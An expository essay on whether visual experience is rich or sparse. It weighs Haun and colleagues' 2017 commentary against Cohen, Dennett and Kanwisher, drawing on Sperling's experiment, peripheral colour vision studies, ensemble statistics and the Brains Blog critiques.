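# Haun, Tononi, Koch and Tsuchiya on the richness of visual experience

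## The dispute over how much we see at a glance

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much a person sees in a single glance. Everyday experience suggests that we see a great deal. *Deflating inflation* (2019), a paper on visual experience, gives the example of the view from Coit Tower in San Francisco, where a visitor on a sunny day has hundreds of buildings, cars and pedestrians in sight at once. Most visitors would say the whole scene looks colourful and detailed. Tests suggest that people see much less, since they cannot identify a playing card at the edge of vision and they overlook large distortions in the outer parts of a picture. After glimpsing a dozen letters for a twentieth of a second, they can name about four.

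On the rich view, a moment of visual experience contains a great deal of definite detail across the whole visual field, which experiments fail to reveal. On the sparse view, it contains a few attended items and coarse summaries of everything else, and only seems to contain more. Haun, Tononi and colleagues defend the rich view in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?*, a four-page "Spotlight Commentary" published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in February 2017. They report no new data but reinterpret other people's experiments. They argue against *What is the bandwidth of perceptual experience?*, a 2016 review by Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher that gives the sparse view its most developed form. In April 2018 the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, published *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, which contains three commentaries on the paper,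 all critical to some degree, and a reply from Haun and colleagues.

### Why people miss so much

The eye partly explains the poor performance. The fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, resolves fine detail. The periphery, which covers the rest of the visual field, has much lower resolution, and its cones (the cells that respond to colour) are further apart. The cortex is similarly uneven. Nico Orlandi, a commentator at the Brains Blog, cites the vision scientist Stuart Anstis's figure that about 25% of the primary visual cortex serves the central 2.5 degrees of the scene. People also disagree about whether this coarseness makes the periphery look less colourful.

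Attention accounts for another part. The philosopher Ned Block describes the standard change blindness procedure in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007). A photograph and a copy with perhaps one object altered appear briefly in turn, over and over, with a blank screen after each. Viewers can watch fifty repetitions without noticing the change, even when it takes up much of the picture. Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Cristian Giron, Hakwan Lau and J.D. Knotts, also writing for the Brains Blog, give the example of a conspicuous black square at the fovea, which people can fail to detect while judging sizes in the periphery.

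Block thinks it is too quick, at least for change blindness, to conclude that these people had no experience of the altered object or the square. He thinks the viewer may well have seen the object that changed, and lacked only the kind of grasp needed to compare it with the next picture. He calls this inattentional inaccessibility, as opposed to inattentional blindness. Both readings predict that the viewer will not report the change, so the missing report is not evidence for one over the other.

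### Experience and access

Block's reading depends on a distinction he introduced in the 1990s between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for someone to have an experience, and cognitive access, which is the availability of a content for reasoning, report and the control of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) notes that "access" can mean that a person is using a content now or only that they could. If someone could describe the colour of the wall behind a speaker but has no reason to, their experience of it is accessible, but they are not accessing it. Access also differs from speech. As Block points out, a patient who has lost all language can still be in pain and make it clear what they want, so the absence of a verbal report proves little.

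How rich experience is and whether it exceeds what access can take up are separate questions. Ian Phillips, the third commentator at the Brains Blog, complains that many theorists assume experience could be rich only if it exceeded access. He makes the same distinction in *The methodological puzzle*. Experience could be rich and fully accessible, provided that access takes in far more than the names of four letters. It could also be fairly modest and still exceed access, if access is even more limited. Phillips adds that "rich" and "sparse" are relative terms, and that anyone who uses them should specify in what respects and compared with what.

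### Sperling's experiment and Block's argument

The most important evidence on both questions comes from an experiment about memory. George Sperling started from the old observation that people insist they have seen more in a brief flash than they can remember afterwards. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) reasoned that asking people to report everything must measure memory as well as sight, because they forget some letters while writing others down. He therefore asked for only a sample of what they had seen, much as an examiner uses a few questions to estimate what a pupil knows. This method works as long as the pupil does not learn the questions too far in advance.

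Sperling showed five trained observers cards lit for 50 milliseconds each. The fullest cards had twelve symbols in three rows of four, with two letters and two digits in each row. In the first condition the observers wrote down everything they could, and they averaged 4.3 symbols in the correct positions. The short flash did not cause this limit, since Sperling varied the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds on smaller cards and found no systematic difference.

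In the other condition, a tone sounded as the card went dark, and observers had to write down only the row it indicated. A high tone meant the top row, a middle tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. The order of tones was random, so observers couldn't know during the flash which row they would have to report. They got about three of the four symbols right, whichever row the tone indicated. Sperling inferred that about three-quarters of the whole card was available to them, an average of 9.1 of the twelve symbols, with individual averages from 8.1 to 11.0. For six-letter cards, the estimate was 5.6 letters.

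When Sperling delayed the tone until a full second after the flash, accuracy on the twelve-symbol cards fell to 38%, or between four and five symbols, which is hardly better than observers managed without a tone. So well over four symbols remain available just after the flash, but most of the extra ones are lost within a second. Sperling treated his estimate as a lower bound on the information available to observers, and he left open whether all of that information was conscious.

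Block closes that gap. Block, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), argues roughly as follows. The observers' success with any row shows that their brains held enough information to identify most of the symbols. The observers also said that they saw all or almost all of them, which is a reason to think that this information was conscious. Yet they could bring only three or four at a time into working memory, the small store that feeds thought and report. Phenomenal consciousness therefore has a higher capacity than cognitive access. This is the overflow thesis. (Block puts the number of available letters at about 10.5, which is above Sperling's own average, but the argument needs only a number well above four.)

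Block claims that the observer sees more letters in total than they can report, although they could have reported any one of them if its row had been cued. He compares this to a lottery, in which any ticket could win but most must lose.

Block also has evidence that the effect is not confined to letters or to the first fraction of a second. Researchers in Amsterdam showed people an array of eight rectangles, removed it, and later showed a second array in which one rectangle might have turned. Without a cue between the arrays, people could keep track of about four rectangles. They could keep track of about seven when a cue picked out one rectangle a second after the first array disappeared, and still five when the cue came after four seconds. Block takes this as a sign of a visual memory that holds more than working memory and lasts much longer than the afterglow in the retina.

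The weak point is the inference that because the letters were available, they were conscious. Cohen and Dennett proposed in 2011 that the brain holds the letters' identities unconsciously until the tone directs attention to them. Before the tone, on this proposal, the observer is conscious of something letter-like in each position but not of any particular letter. Block answers that nobody has independent evidence of such a detailed unconscious store. He cites one direct test, in which people who said they had seen nothing of a tilted grid still compared it correctly with a later one, but only slightly more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Unconscious memory that weak seems unable to hold five rectangles for four seconds. The comparison is loose, however, because the experimenters had masked the grid so that it was barely visible, and a weak stimulus may leave a weak trace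 whether or not anyone is conscious of it. So the case for overflow still depends heavily on what Sperling's observers said about their own experience.

### The case for the sparse view

Such testimony was awkward for earlier sparse accounts. If people experience only the few things they attend to, they must be wrong to believe that they see a whole detailed scene. One well-known explanation compares this mistake to thinking that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time you look. Whenever people check part of the scene, they attend to it, so they find detail there and assume they were experiencing it all along.

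Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher offer a better explanation of the impression of richness. They accept that people can report very little from any one moment, but add that vision exploits the regularity and redundancy of ordinary scenes to form ensemble statistics, which are summary properties of a group or region such as its average size or colour. A person looking at a tree might experience a few leaves individually and the rest as a mass with a certain texture and range of greens. The impression of richness then has a real basis, because the summary carries information about the whole tree and attention can reveal detail in any part of it on demand. The failures on tests are still what we would expect if the sparse view were right.

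Plenty of evidence shows that people form such summaries, and Brady and Tenenbaum review much of it in *A Probabilistic Model of Visual Working Memory* (2013). People can remember the average size of a set of circles while knowing little or nothing about the size of any one circle, and they can judge the average emotion of a group of faces. They notice a change from mostly black squares to mostly white ones more easily than a comparable change that keeps the overall balance the same. Later work points in a similar direction. Cohen et al. (2022), in *The Bandwidth of Perceptual Awareness Is Constrained by Specific High-Level Visual Features*, found that a very small fraction of the features in the higher layers of an image-recognition network could predict how often observers noticed alterations to pictures about as well as the data allowed.

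Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher draw on an experiment by Brady and Tenenbaum that shows how the two ingredients might work together. Participants saw square arrays of 25 red and blue dots (half of the 130 participants saw black and white squares in the same patterns instead). Some arrays were random and others had stripes or blocks of colour. Each array appeared for 750 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for one second. Then either the same array or one with a single dot recoloured appeared in a different place, and participants said "same" or "different".

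They did surprisingly well. They caught 74% of the changes and gave false alarms on 10% of the unchanged trials. The usual way to turn such figures into a number of remembered items supposes that a person stores *K* of the *N* dots perfectly, always catches a change to one of those, and otherwise guesses "different" at the false-alarm rate. Writing *H* for the rate of hits and *F* for the rate of false alarms, this gives

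*K* = *N* (*H* − *F*) / (1 − *F*) = 25 × (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 17.8.

Nearly eighteen dots is about five times the capacity that experiments of this kind normally find. That would support the rich view, but the estimate depends on a formula that treats every dot as a separate item. If that were right, all 24 arrays should have been equally hard. Instead, some changes were easy for almost everyone and others were too hard for almost everyone.

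Brady and Tenenbaum therefore built a model in which the observer stores a summary and a few exceptions. The summary consists of two numbers, *G*ₕ and *G*ᵥ, which measure how strongly dots tend to match their horizontal and vertical neighbours. The probability of an array under a given summary is proportional to exp(*G*ₕ*S*ₕ + *G*ᵥ*S*ᵥ), where *S*ₕ and *S*ᵥ are the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs in each direction. High values of both *G*s describe large smooth patches, and a high *G*ₕ with a negative *G*ᵥ describes horizontal stripes. The exceptions are the dots that fit the summary worst, which the model stores individually. When the test array appears, a dot that breaks a stripe is evidence of a change even if the observer never stored that dot.

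With only four stored dots and a two-number summary, the model matched human performance. Its *d*′, a measure of how well someone tells changed arrays from unchanged ones, was 2.25, against the participants' 2.18. It also predicted fairly well which arrays people would find hard (a correlation of 0.72). Without the summary at the moment of comparison, it needed about eighteen dots to do as well as people did. This is the best evidence for the sparse view, since an observer with only four dots and the summary in mind might well feel that they had seen the whole array.

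The first of two reasons for caution comes from the same paper. In a rival model with no summary, the observer groups neighbouring dots of one colour into chunks and stores four chunks. This model came nearly as close to human performance (a *d*′ of 2.08), although it was worse at predicting which arrays were hard (0.58). Someone who stores a block of eight red dots has stored the colour of every dot in it, which is much more definite than a statistic. Success on this task therefore does not establish that participants experienced the rest of the array only as a summary.

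The other reason is the blank second between arrays. The task measures what people can remember from one array to the next, and Sperling had shown how much they can forget in that time. A person might have experienced each of the 25 dots in its own colour while the array was on the screen and remembered only the gist. The sparse theorist can reply that this lost detail is speculation, and that theorists should not attribute experiences to people if those experiences don't affect what they do. Whether that reply is fair depends a good deal on how much one trusts people's descriptions of their own experience.

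### The reply from Haun and colleagues

Haun and colleagues trust people's descriptions of their visual experience more than Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher do. They argue that visual experience is very much as it immediately seems to be, and that scientists should treat its richness as something to explain. Their first argument is that measurements of peripheral vision mostly support what people report about it, including its colour, once the experimenter allows for its lower resolution. Their second is that standard laboratory tasks conceal most of what people could say about what they saw, because they restrict people to a few answers fixed in advance.

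For the most part, Haun et al. claim in their second argument only that if subjects leave out most of what they see in a display like Sperling's, that is "simply because they are not asked". This claim concerns richness and leaves open whether anything overflows access. It is weaker than the claim that summaries often attribute to the paper, that people experience more than they can report.

The commentary says little about what a rich experience would consist of, as Phillips complained. In their reply at the Brains Blog, the authors use the coloured dots to explain their view, asking what it would be like to experience a few items and a summary. On their reading of Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher, the observer sees perhaps three or four actual discs and has a statistical feeling that there are others, in a square arrangement, each probably red or probably blue. These other discs do not appear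 in the experience, so they have no colour in it. The authors find this "literally inconceivable in terms of phenomenology" and quite alien to their own definite experience of an array of many coloured discs.

This begins as an argument and ends as an appeal to introspection. The first part draws out a consequence of the sparse view, and it is fair to ask anyone who holds that view what an experience of a summary is like. Block made a similar point about letters in 2011, when he said it was hard to understand what it would mean to be conscious of letterness without any specific shape. But the step meant to refute the view is a report that the array seems a certain way to four people and that they cannot imagine the alternative. Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher already accept that the array seems full of definite discs, and they claim that it seems so because of the summary. Repeating that it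 seems so doesn't count against them unless there is a separate reason to trust introspection here, and that reason would have to come from the psychophysics.

*An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) contains a more promising version of the objection. Suppose someone sees a group of circles of different sizes off to one side, and the experience rests on a representation of their average size. Whatever underlies an experience ought to match it in content, so each circle should look average in size. If the circles look different in size, there must be more to the experience than an average. This last step still relies on what people say they see, but they only have to judge whether some circles look bigger than others, which is much easier to trust than a judgement about what is conceivable.

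The objection is strongest against a summary made of a few averages, but a sparse theorist can propose a more detailed one. *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) distinguishes ensemble properties, such as the mean size of a set of items, from a much larger body of image statistics that the visual system may compute across the whole field, whatever it contains. In *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021) found that people's explicit reports of summary statistics underestimate how rich their perception of ensembles is. A summary this detailed might preserve the differences between the circles, and perhaps the colours of most of the dots. It would also bring the sparse view much closer to the rich one. Phillips wonders whether even the ensemble statistics that Haun and colleagues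 reject might be as rich as their own position requires.

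## Whether the edge of vision is as colourful and sharp as it seems

In their first argument, Haun and colleagues claim that people experience colour in the periphery in essentially the same way as at the fovea, with no more help from memory, expectation or attention. They say the main difference is resolution, since a coloured patch has to be larger in the periphery before anyone can see its colour. They are answering critics of the rich view, who often argue that the colour people report at the edge of vision must come from memory or guesswork because cones are sparser outside the fovea.

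### Enlarging the stimulus

The cone counts are less damaging than they sound. Tyler (2015), in *Peripheral Color Demo*, notes that the central 5 degrees of the retina hold only about 50,000 cones, or 1% of the total. The rest lie further out, where they still make up about a third of the light-catching surface. (A degree of visual angle is roughly the width of a centimetre at arm's length.)

The visual cortex devotes more area to the fovea than to the periphery. Cortical magnification scaling compensates by enlarging a stimulus with its eccentricity (its distance from the point of gaze, in degrees), so that it stimulates a similar area of cortex wherever it falls. Tyler drew arrays of coloured disks that grow towards the rim in this way. When a reader looks steadily at the centre from a few inches away, the outer disks are at an eccentricity of about 45 degrees, and Tyler finds their colours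 at least as vivid as those at the fovea. A row of equal-sized disks across the same picture looks less colourful towards its ends.

A demonstration like this relies on each reader's judgement, but formal measurements agree with it, although some of the best cover only the inner part of the visual field. Webster, Halen and colleagues (2010), in *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery*, found that hues look much more alike at the fovea and at 8 degrees than the retina's changing sensitivity would predict. In *Cortical magnification eliminates differences in contrast sensitivity* (2023), scaling the stimuli removed the difference in contrast sensitivity between 2 and 6 degrees.

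How much enlargement people need depends on the kind of pattern. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, uses a standard rule for acuity, the finest pattern a person can resolve:

acuity at eccentricity *E* = foveal acuity × *E*₂ / (*E* + *E*₂)

The constant *E*₂ is the eccentricity at which acuity falls to half its foveal value. Haun sets it at 6.22 degrees for light-dark patterns and 1.82 degrees for red-green ones. To be resolved at 20 degrees, a light-dark pattern must be (20 + 6.22) / 6.22 ≈ 4.2 times as large as at the fovea, and a red-green pattern (20 + 1.82) / 1.82 ≈ 12 times as large. If someone can just make out red and green stripes 1 millimetre wide when looking straight at them, they will need stripes 12 millimetres wide at 20 degrees.

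Newer measurements suggest that these constants are only approximate. At 10 degrees, the rule gives a 2.6-fold loss for light-dark patterns and a 6.5-fold loss for red-green. *Resolution limit of the eye* (2025) reports 2.3-fold and 4.9-fold losses, and a 4.8-fold loss for yellow-violet. Haun therefore probably overstates the loss for red-green, and probably understates it for blue-yellow, where Haun uses the same constant as for light-dark.

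### Objects that do not grow

Two of the commentaries at the Brains Blog object that the scaling is artificial. Giron, Lau and Knotts accept that people can name the colour of a playing card or an orange at the edge of vision if it is big enough. But they note that real oranges do not get bigger as they move into the periphery, and that people's impression of a colourful periphery concerns real scenes. Orlandi thinks the need for scaling supports the sparse view, and adds that scaling does not restore performance on some tasks, such as detecting mirror symmetry.

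Haun and colleagues reply that natural scenes are scale invariant, meaning that they contain structure at every size. A cell that covers a large region of the periphery is therefore about as likely to encounter a patch of colour it responds to as a cell that covers a tiny region at the fovea. Small things, which the fovea sees better, are no more colourful than large ones.

The scaling evidence is a good answer to the claim that the periphery receives too little colour to look colourful, but it does not help with the orange. Someone could see colour in every direction, from sky, grass and walls, and still miss the colours of most of the small objects in front of them. So the evidence supports a Coit Tower visitor's claim that the whole view is colourful, but not a claim to see the colour of every parked car at once.

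Things can also look sharp without being legible. Anstis observed that the world doesn't look blurry to us just because we can't see bacteria, though an eye a thousand times sharper could see them. We don't notice that detail is missing when it is too fine for the visual system to register, and Haun applies this to the periphery. Phillips cites another of Anstis's observations, that a page of text seems equally sharp and readable all over, but anyone who keeps their eyes on the middle and attends to the margins will find that they can't read them. To Phillips, this sounds much closer to the view of Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher than Haun and colleagues allow.

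Haun and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Wallis, Bethge and Wichmann as evidence against explaining peripheral vision by ensemble statistics. The experimenters altered pictures while preserving everything that the periphery encodes according to a model. People could still pick out the altered picture as the odd one without looking directly at the pictures, so they must have been using something the model leaves out. Haun and colleagues conclude that no known summary statistic captures how the periphery looks.

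Phillips finds the conclusion hasty. Wallis and colleagues tested only two transformations, one based on blur and the other on texture, and used an extremely strict test. They were also willing to call peripheral vision compressed. A sparse theorist can also appeal to a larger set of image statistics. *What Modern Vision Science Reveals About the Awareness Puzzle* (Rosenholtz 2017) describes an encoding that uses as many as 1,000 of them for each region of the visual field and preserves the gist of a street scene but not the words on a sign. The 2016 result counts against the view that peripheral vision is simply blurred, but it doesn't rule out summaries like this one.

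### Haun's model of the visual field

In a 2021 study, Haun set out to calculate whether natural scenes give the periphery enough colour and detail. He built a computer model with a set of filters at every point in its visual field. Each filter responds to one kind of contrast (light-dark, red-green or blue-yellow) at one of four orientations and one of several sizes. The finest filter at each point responds best to patterns three times coarser than the acuity limit there. The sets therefore differ in scale across the visual field, but are otherwise almost the same. Haun fitted the model to published measurements of human vision, so it shares the weaknesses of human peripheral vision, including poor sensitivity to small coloured patterns.

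The test images were 100 photographs from Wikipedia's featured panoramas, most of which Haun chose for being colourful. Each filled a square 32 degrees across, from 1 degree left of the point of gaze to 31 degrees right. From the filters' responses Haun reconstructed a "visible image", giving each piece of contrast a weight equal to

Φ(*d*′/2) − Φ(−*d*′/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d*′ measures how far the response stands out from noise. The weight is the difference between an observer's rates of hits and false alarms. It is 0 for a response that nobody could tell from noise, 0.68 for a *d*′ of 2 and nearly 1 for a *d*′ of 8. Much of the contrast in the photographs was high enough to pass easily.

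Haun measured colourfulness by saturation (how vivid the colours are) and hue entropy (how varied they are). Entropy would be 0 bits if every coloured point had the same hue and 8 bits if all 256 hue categories were equally common. The scenes averaged around 4 bits, the same as a scene with 16 equally common hues.

The result depends on how much of the picture one samples at each eccentricity. Haun first used a window that grows towards the periphery, as the area covered by human attention does. With this window, saturation hardly changed with eccentricity, and hue entropy rose by about 0.01 bits per degree. With a fixed window 3.75 degrees in radius, the most vivid colours gradually weakened and entropy fell by about 0.04 bits per degree.

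Over 30 degrees, that second figure adds up to a loss of 1.2 bits out of roughly 4, which is like going from 16 equally common hues to seven. Haun still calls the overall effect negligible, arguing that a fixed window is unrealistic and probably impossible for a human observer, while the growing window may err in the other direction, so the true change is somewhere between a slight rise and a slight fall. This is reasonable as a prediction of what people would say if they compared regions by attending to them. But the growing window tends to overstate how much colour is there, because a larger sample will usually contain more hues. The safest conclusion is that the periphery keeps most of its colour, with some loss in the variety of hues.

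Haun counted an edge as sharp if filters of every size at that point responded strongly to it, meaning that it had detail as fine as the filters there could register. By this measure, the share of sharp edges increased towards the periphery under both sampling rules. The definition partly guarantees this, since filters in the periphery are coarser and an edge needs less fine detail to make them all respond. However, independent evidence suggests that the definition is roughly right. In the 1990s, Galvin and colleagues found that people match a blurred edge in the periphery to a less blurred one at the fovea, so peripheral edges look sharper than they would if viewed directly. Haun's model slightly exaggerates this effect far from the fovea.

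All the data behind the model came from people attending to the stimulus. Haun simulated a loss of attention by reducing the filters' maximum response by 25%. The saturation of the most vivid colours fell only from 0.54 to 0.51, and hue entropy from 4.31 to 4.25 bits. Sharp edges declined more, from about 27% of the image to 21%. Colour changed little because vivid colours produce such strong responses. Halving a *d*′ of 8 reduces its weight in the visible image by only about 5%, whereas halving a *d*′ of 2 reduces it from 0.68 to 0.38. If inattention impairs human vision more than the simulation assumes, the losses will be larger.

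Haun cautions that the study bears on what is visible, though not on what people experience. It refutes the argument that peripheral vision *cannot* support colour and sharpness, but the model does not rule out that people need attention to experience them. The model also omits crowding, the difficulty of making out a peripheral object when others surround it.

### Taking the colour away

If people experience colour across the whole visual field, they should notice when most of it disappears. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested this with 160 people in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their gaze. The participants looked around five filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, for 20 seconds each, with no other task. Seven seconds into the last scene, colour began to fade everywhere except around the point where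 they were looking. This coloured area moved with their gaze, so they saw colour wherever they looked. The periphery was fully grey after five more seconds and stayed grey for the last eight.

The experimenters then asked a series of questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether the colours had been different. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no to every question and confirmed it after seeing the effect again. When the colour ended 10 degrees from the point of gaze, 70% of people noticed the change and almost a third missed it, though less than 5% of the visual field was in colour. The share who noticed fell to 50% at 17.5 degrees, 35% at 25 degrees and 17% at 32.5 degrees, with 40 people in each condition.

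Everyone could see the grey periphery once the experimenters pointed it out. In a second experiment, 20 people who were watching for the loss of colour detected it about half the time even when it began around 37.5 degrees out. This fits Haun's model well, since it means that the colour was visible. Most people were not paying attention to it.

Experiments with briefly shown photographs give similar results. Discover Magazine describes a 2020 experiment by Cohen and Rubenstein in which 75% of people failed to spot altered colours while looking for faces in the centre of the images. When they only had to judge whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, 40% missed the alteration. It made no difference whether the experimenters removed the colours or changed them to different hues.

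Block's distinction between inattentional blindness and inattentional inaccessibility also applies here. *An embarrassment of richnesses* adds that people who attend too narrowly to notice that the scene has turned grey may also fail to notice that their experience has. Cohen, Botch and Robertson concede that their design cannot logically separate blindness from inaccessibility or from forgetting. But they think it would be surprising if someone were aware of such a drastic change for several seconds and then immediately forgot it. This is a fair argument against forgetting, but a weaker one against the suggestion that people never compared the grey periphery with the coloured one.

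The brain may also supply the missing colour, perhaps from memory. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) had 12 people study scenes in virtual reality and then turn their heads towards a view that was grey outside a central circle. Six of them first saw an adjacent part of the same scene, and two of these six (33%) noticed the missing colour. The other six first saw a plain grey image, and none of them noticed. If two of the 12 were going to notice anyway, both would be in the first group by chance 23% of the time, so the difference is very weak evidence. It also points away from the simplest version of the idea, because if memory filled in the missing colour, people with a fresh memory of the scene should have noticed its absence less often.

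### Overestimating or filling in

The main alternative to the view that peripheral detail is real is subjective inflation, the proposal that people overestimate what they see in peripheral or unattended parts of the visual field. They do overestimate it when they have to predict it. Cohen, Feibes and Shanahan (2025), in *Observers overestimate how much they see across the visual field*, asked people to show with their arms how far out they could tell Taylor Swift from Margot Robbie. People guessed 53 degrees on average, but managed only 17 when tested on a display that covered 180 degrees. Recognising faces takes fine detail, though, which Haun and colleagues agree the periphery lacks. The result shows that people misjudge what their eyesight can do, but it is weaker evidence about how the periphery looks to them at any moment.

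Lau and other defenders of inflation rely on a subtler finding. When experimenters raise the contrast of peripheral stimuli so that people detect them as well as foveal ones, people still say "I saw it" more readily in the periphery, including when nothing was there. Haun and colleagues concede that people may be prone to such mistakes with barely visible stimuli, but reply that the bias hardly matters for clearly visible ones, which are so far above the noise that people almost never report one when it is absent. *Deflating inflation* questions whether the bias reflects perception at all. Its discoverers think it does because it persists despite feedback after every trial, but the paper points out that superstitions also persist despite contrary evidence.

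Inflation also seems to imply that people are too confident about what they see in the periphery, and the evidence is mixed. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, had 15 people judge the tilt of one striped patch at the fovea and another 30 degrees away, then choose which judgement was more likely to be correct. People favoured the foveal judgement even when they did equally well on both. The bias reversed in Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, where 12 people judged whether a scene was a beach, desert, forest or mountain. Confidence seems to depend on whether the task suits peripheral vision. A general tendency to overrate the periphery would not produce this pattern, although people might still be wrong about colour in particular.

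Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, conclude that inflation cannot be the whole explanation and that the visual system actually fills in some of what the periphery lacks. They point to the uniformity illusion, in which people stare at the centre of a pattern until its different surroundings seem to match it. In a 2026 experiment, Otten and colleagues waited for people to report the illusion and then changed the centre to match the surroundings. The whole display was now uniform, but many people went on seeing the surroundings in the illusory colour or size. This is hard to explain as a careless belief about the periphery. However, the illusion usually takes several seconds of steady fixation, while in ordinary viewing the eyes move three or four times a second.

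Familiar objects provide evidence that does not depend on long fixation. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey tend to make it slightly blue, as if to cancel the yellow they expect to see. According to Beatson and colleagues, such adjustments are larger 10 degrees into the periphery than at the fovea, so expectations about colour affect appearance more where the signal is less reliable.

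In a 2007 study by Balas and Sinha, people judged briefly shown scenes to be in full colour when a large part of each was grey. Haun and colleagues can welcome such findings. They hold that an illusory experience is still a real one, so they would not dismiss these reports merely because they are wrong about the picture. Giron, Lau and Knotts doubt that the brain could fill in so much colour at once. If it does not, the people in the study only think they see the colour.

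The same question arises when someone in the virtual-reality headset says that the whole scene was in colour, because they would give that answer in any of three cases. If they experienced grey without realising it, they were wrong about their own experience, and Haun and colleagues have less reason to trust such reports. If their brain supplied the colour, the report was accurate and the experience was rich, but the evidence from enlarged disks and natural scenes does not explain it, because the colour did not come from good peripheral vision. If they had no definite experience of colour at the edge of vision and only believed that they did, the sparse view is right about them.

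## Whether people see more than experiments ask about

Haun and colleagues' second argument is against forced-choice tasks, in which participants choose from a small, fixed set of answers. They object that these answers nearly always concern high-level categories, such as whether a face is male or female or which of 25 letters appeared, because such answers are easy to collect and score. Anyone who looks only at the results may conclude that experience consists of little more than nameable items.

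### What Sperling did not ask

The main example is Sperling's card of twelve symbols. Haun and colleagues think observers could have reported much more than the names of about four symbols. Observers could have said that there were many black marks in rows and columns, forming a rectangle, with no depth or movement. They could have described a bright, even background that extended in space and contained a great many distinguishable places, each with its own neighbours. An observer who reported an A could have added that it was in the top row on the right and had two slanting edges and a horizontal one. Observers could also have said with confidence that they did not see, for example, a Bernese mountain dog or the president.

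Observers didn't mention the rows or the background because Sperling didn't ask about them. But he did ask for every symbol on the card, and they still left out about eight, so the lack of a question can't explain those omissions. Haun and colleagues accept that people may be unable to identify many of the symbols. They therefore argue that the experience includes other kinds of content, and give no reason to think that observers saw the eight missing symbols as particular letters and digits.

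Phillips was also puzzled that Haun and colleagues introduce Sperling's experiment as one that researchers cite to show how little people see. On the Brains Blog, he points out that researchers usually cite it to show that people see much more than they can report. He adds that asking only about letters let Sperling measure the effect of a cue very precisely, and that it would be a mistake to infer from this method that experience is made up of letters.

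Haun and colleagues also cite evidence that people take in things they have no reason to notice. In a 2016 study by Kaunitz, Rowe and Tsuchiya, people who searched crowds for certain faces remembered particular other faces far better than a sparse account might suggest. But people who search a crowd usually look at many faces in turn, so good memory for those faces is weak evidence about how much they experience in a single glance.

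Haun and colleagues propose analysing natural speech and drawings to find out what forced choice misses. In a 2007 experiment by Fei-Fei and colleagues, people described photographs in their own words after seeing them for as little as 27 milliseconds, and their descriptions contained far more than a yes-or-no answer could. Haun and colleagues suggest collecting such descriptions from large numbers of people online and analysing them with language software, which might also estimate the speaker's confidence in each phrase. Artistically talented subjects could draw what they saw, and image-recognition software could analyse the sketches.

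Haun and colleagues admit that it would be harder to tell from free description whether someone is reporting an experience or a plausible guess, but they say that traditional methods face exactly the same problem. Phillips thinks this is somewhat misleading, because researchers use simple tasks in order to work out how people reach their answers. It is fairly easy to separate what someone saw from their willingness to say yes when there are only two possible answers, but much harder when they have written a page of free description. He also notes that several studies cited in favour of the rich view used forced choice.

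### Space as an unreported content

The largest item Haun and colleagues add to the list is space itself, since they think people usually take for granted the immense number of regions they experience and how those regions are arranged. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) explain this idea in detail and ask the reader to look at the night sky, which resembles an extended canvas. A person can pick out a "spot" anywhere on it, of any size from a single star to the whole sky.

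Haun and Tononi argue that the canvas feels extended because of how its spots are related. Every spot partly overlaps some other spot, and the area they share is also a spot (connection). The two overlapping spots together make up a larger spot (fusion). Spots also contain smaller spots and lie within larger ones (inclusion). Together, these relations give each spot its location, size and boundary, and its distance from other spots.

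Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, describe what would happen if one of the relations were missing. Without connection, neighbouring spots would be at no definite distance from one another, and without fusion, space would feel fragmented. With no spatial structure at all, colours would seem to lie on top of one another, much as smells do. For the detailed account of extension, they refer readers to the 2019 paper and to Haun and Tononi's *The unfathomable richness of seeing* (2025), in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

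Haun and Tononi argue that even an empty visual field is full of content. If a bright dot appears in a dark sky, they reason, it cannot appear out of nowhere, so a spot of the same size must already have been there, only dark. They also think that experiencing space needs no attention, since someone walking along a country road with nothing particular in mind still experiences the space around them.

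The number of spots increases very quickly with the size of the field. For example, a square field of 100 by 100 smallest distinguishable places contains about 25.5 million spots, counting only rectangles. There are 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 ways to choose the left and right edges and another 5,050 ways to choose the top and bottom, so the total is 5,050².

If each of these is part of the experience, the experience is rich. But all 25.5 million follow from the size of the grid, so they are the same for a blank wall as for the view from Coit Tower. A sparse theorist could accept every one of them and still deny that the visitor sees the colours of more than a few cars. The argument from the bright dot is also open to doubt. It shows that a dot could appear anywhere in the sky, but it doesn't by itself show that the person was already experiencing each of those places separately.

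### Whether the description is only a gist

Giron, Lau and Knotts raise a more general difficulty. An observer might say that there were many black marks in rows and columns on a bright background. If that isn't a gist, they argue, Haun and colleagues need to explain where gist ends and rich perception begins. In their reply, Haun and colleagues don't say where that boundary is.

The objection seems right about most of the description, which would fit thousands of different cards equally well. The edges of the A are more specific, but the observer had already reported that letter. For the other figures, Haun and colleagues claim only that people can tell they are letter-like, and they cite a 2009 experiment by de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider. According to *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* (Liang, Gallagher and Tsuchiya, 2022), people in that experiment expected letters so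 strongly that they reported made-up letters as real ones. One would expect this mistake if they had only a general impression of letters.

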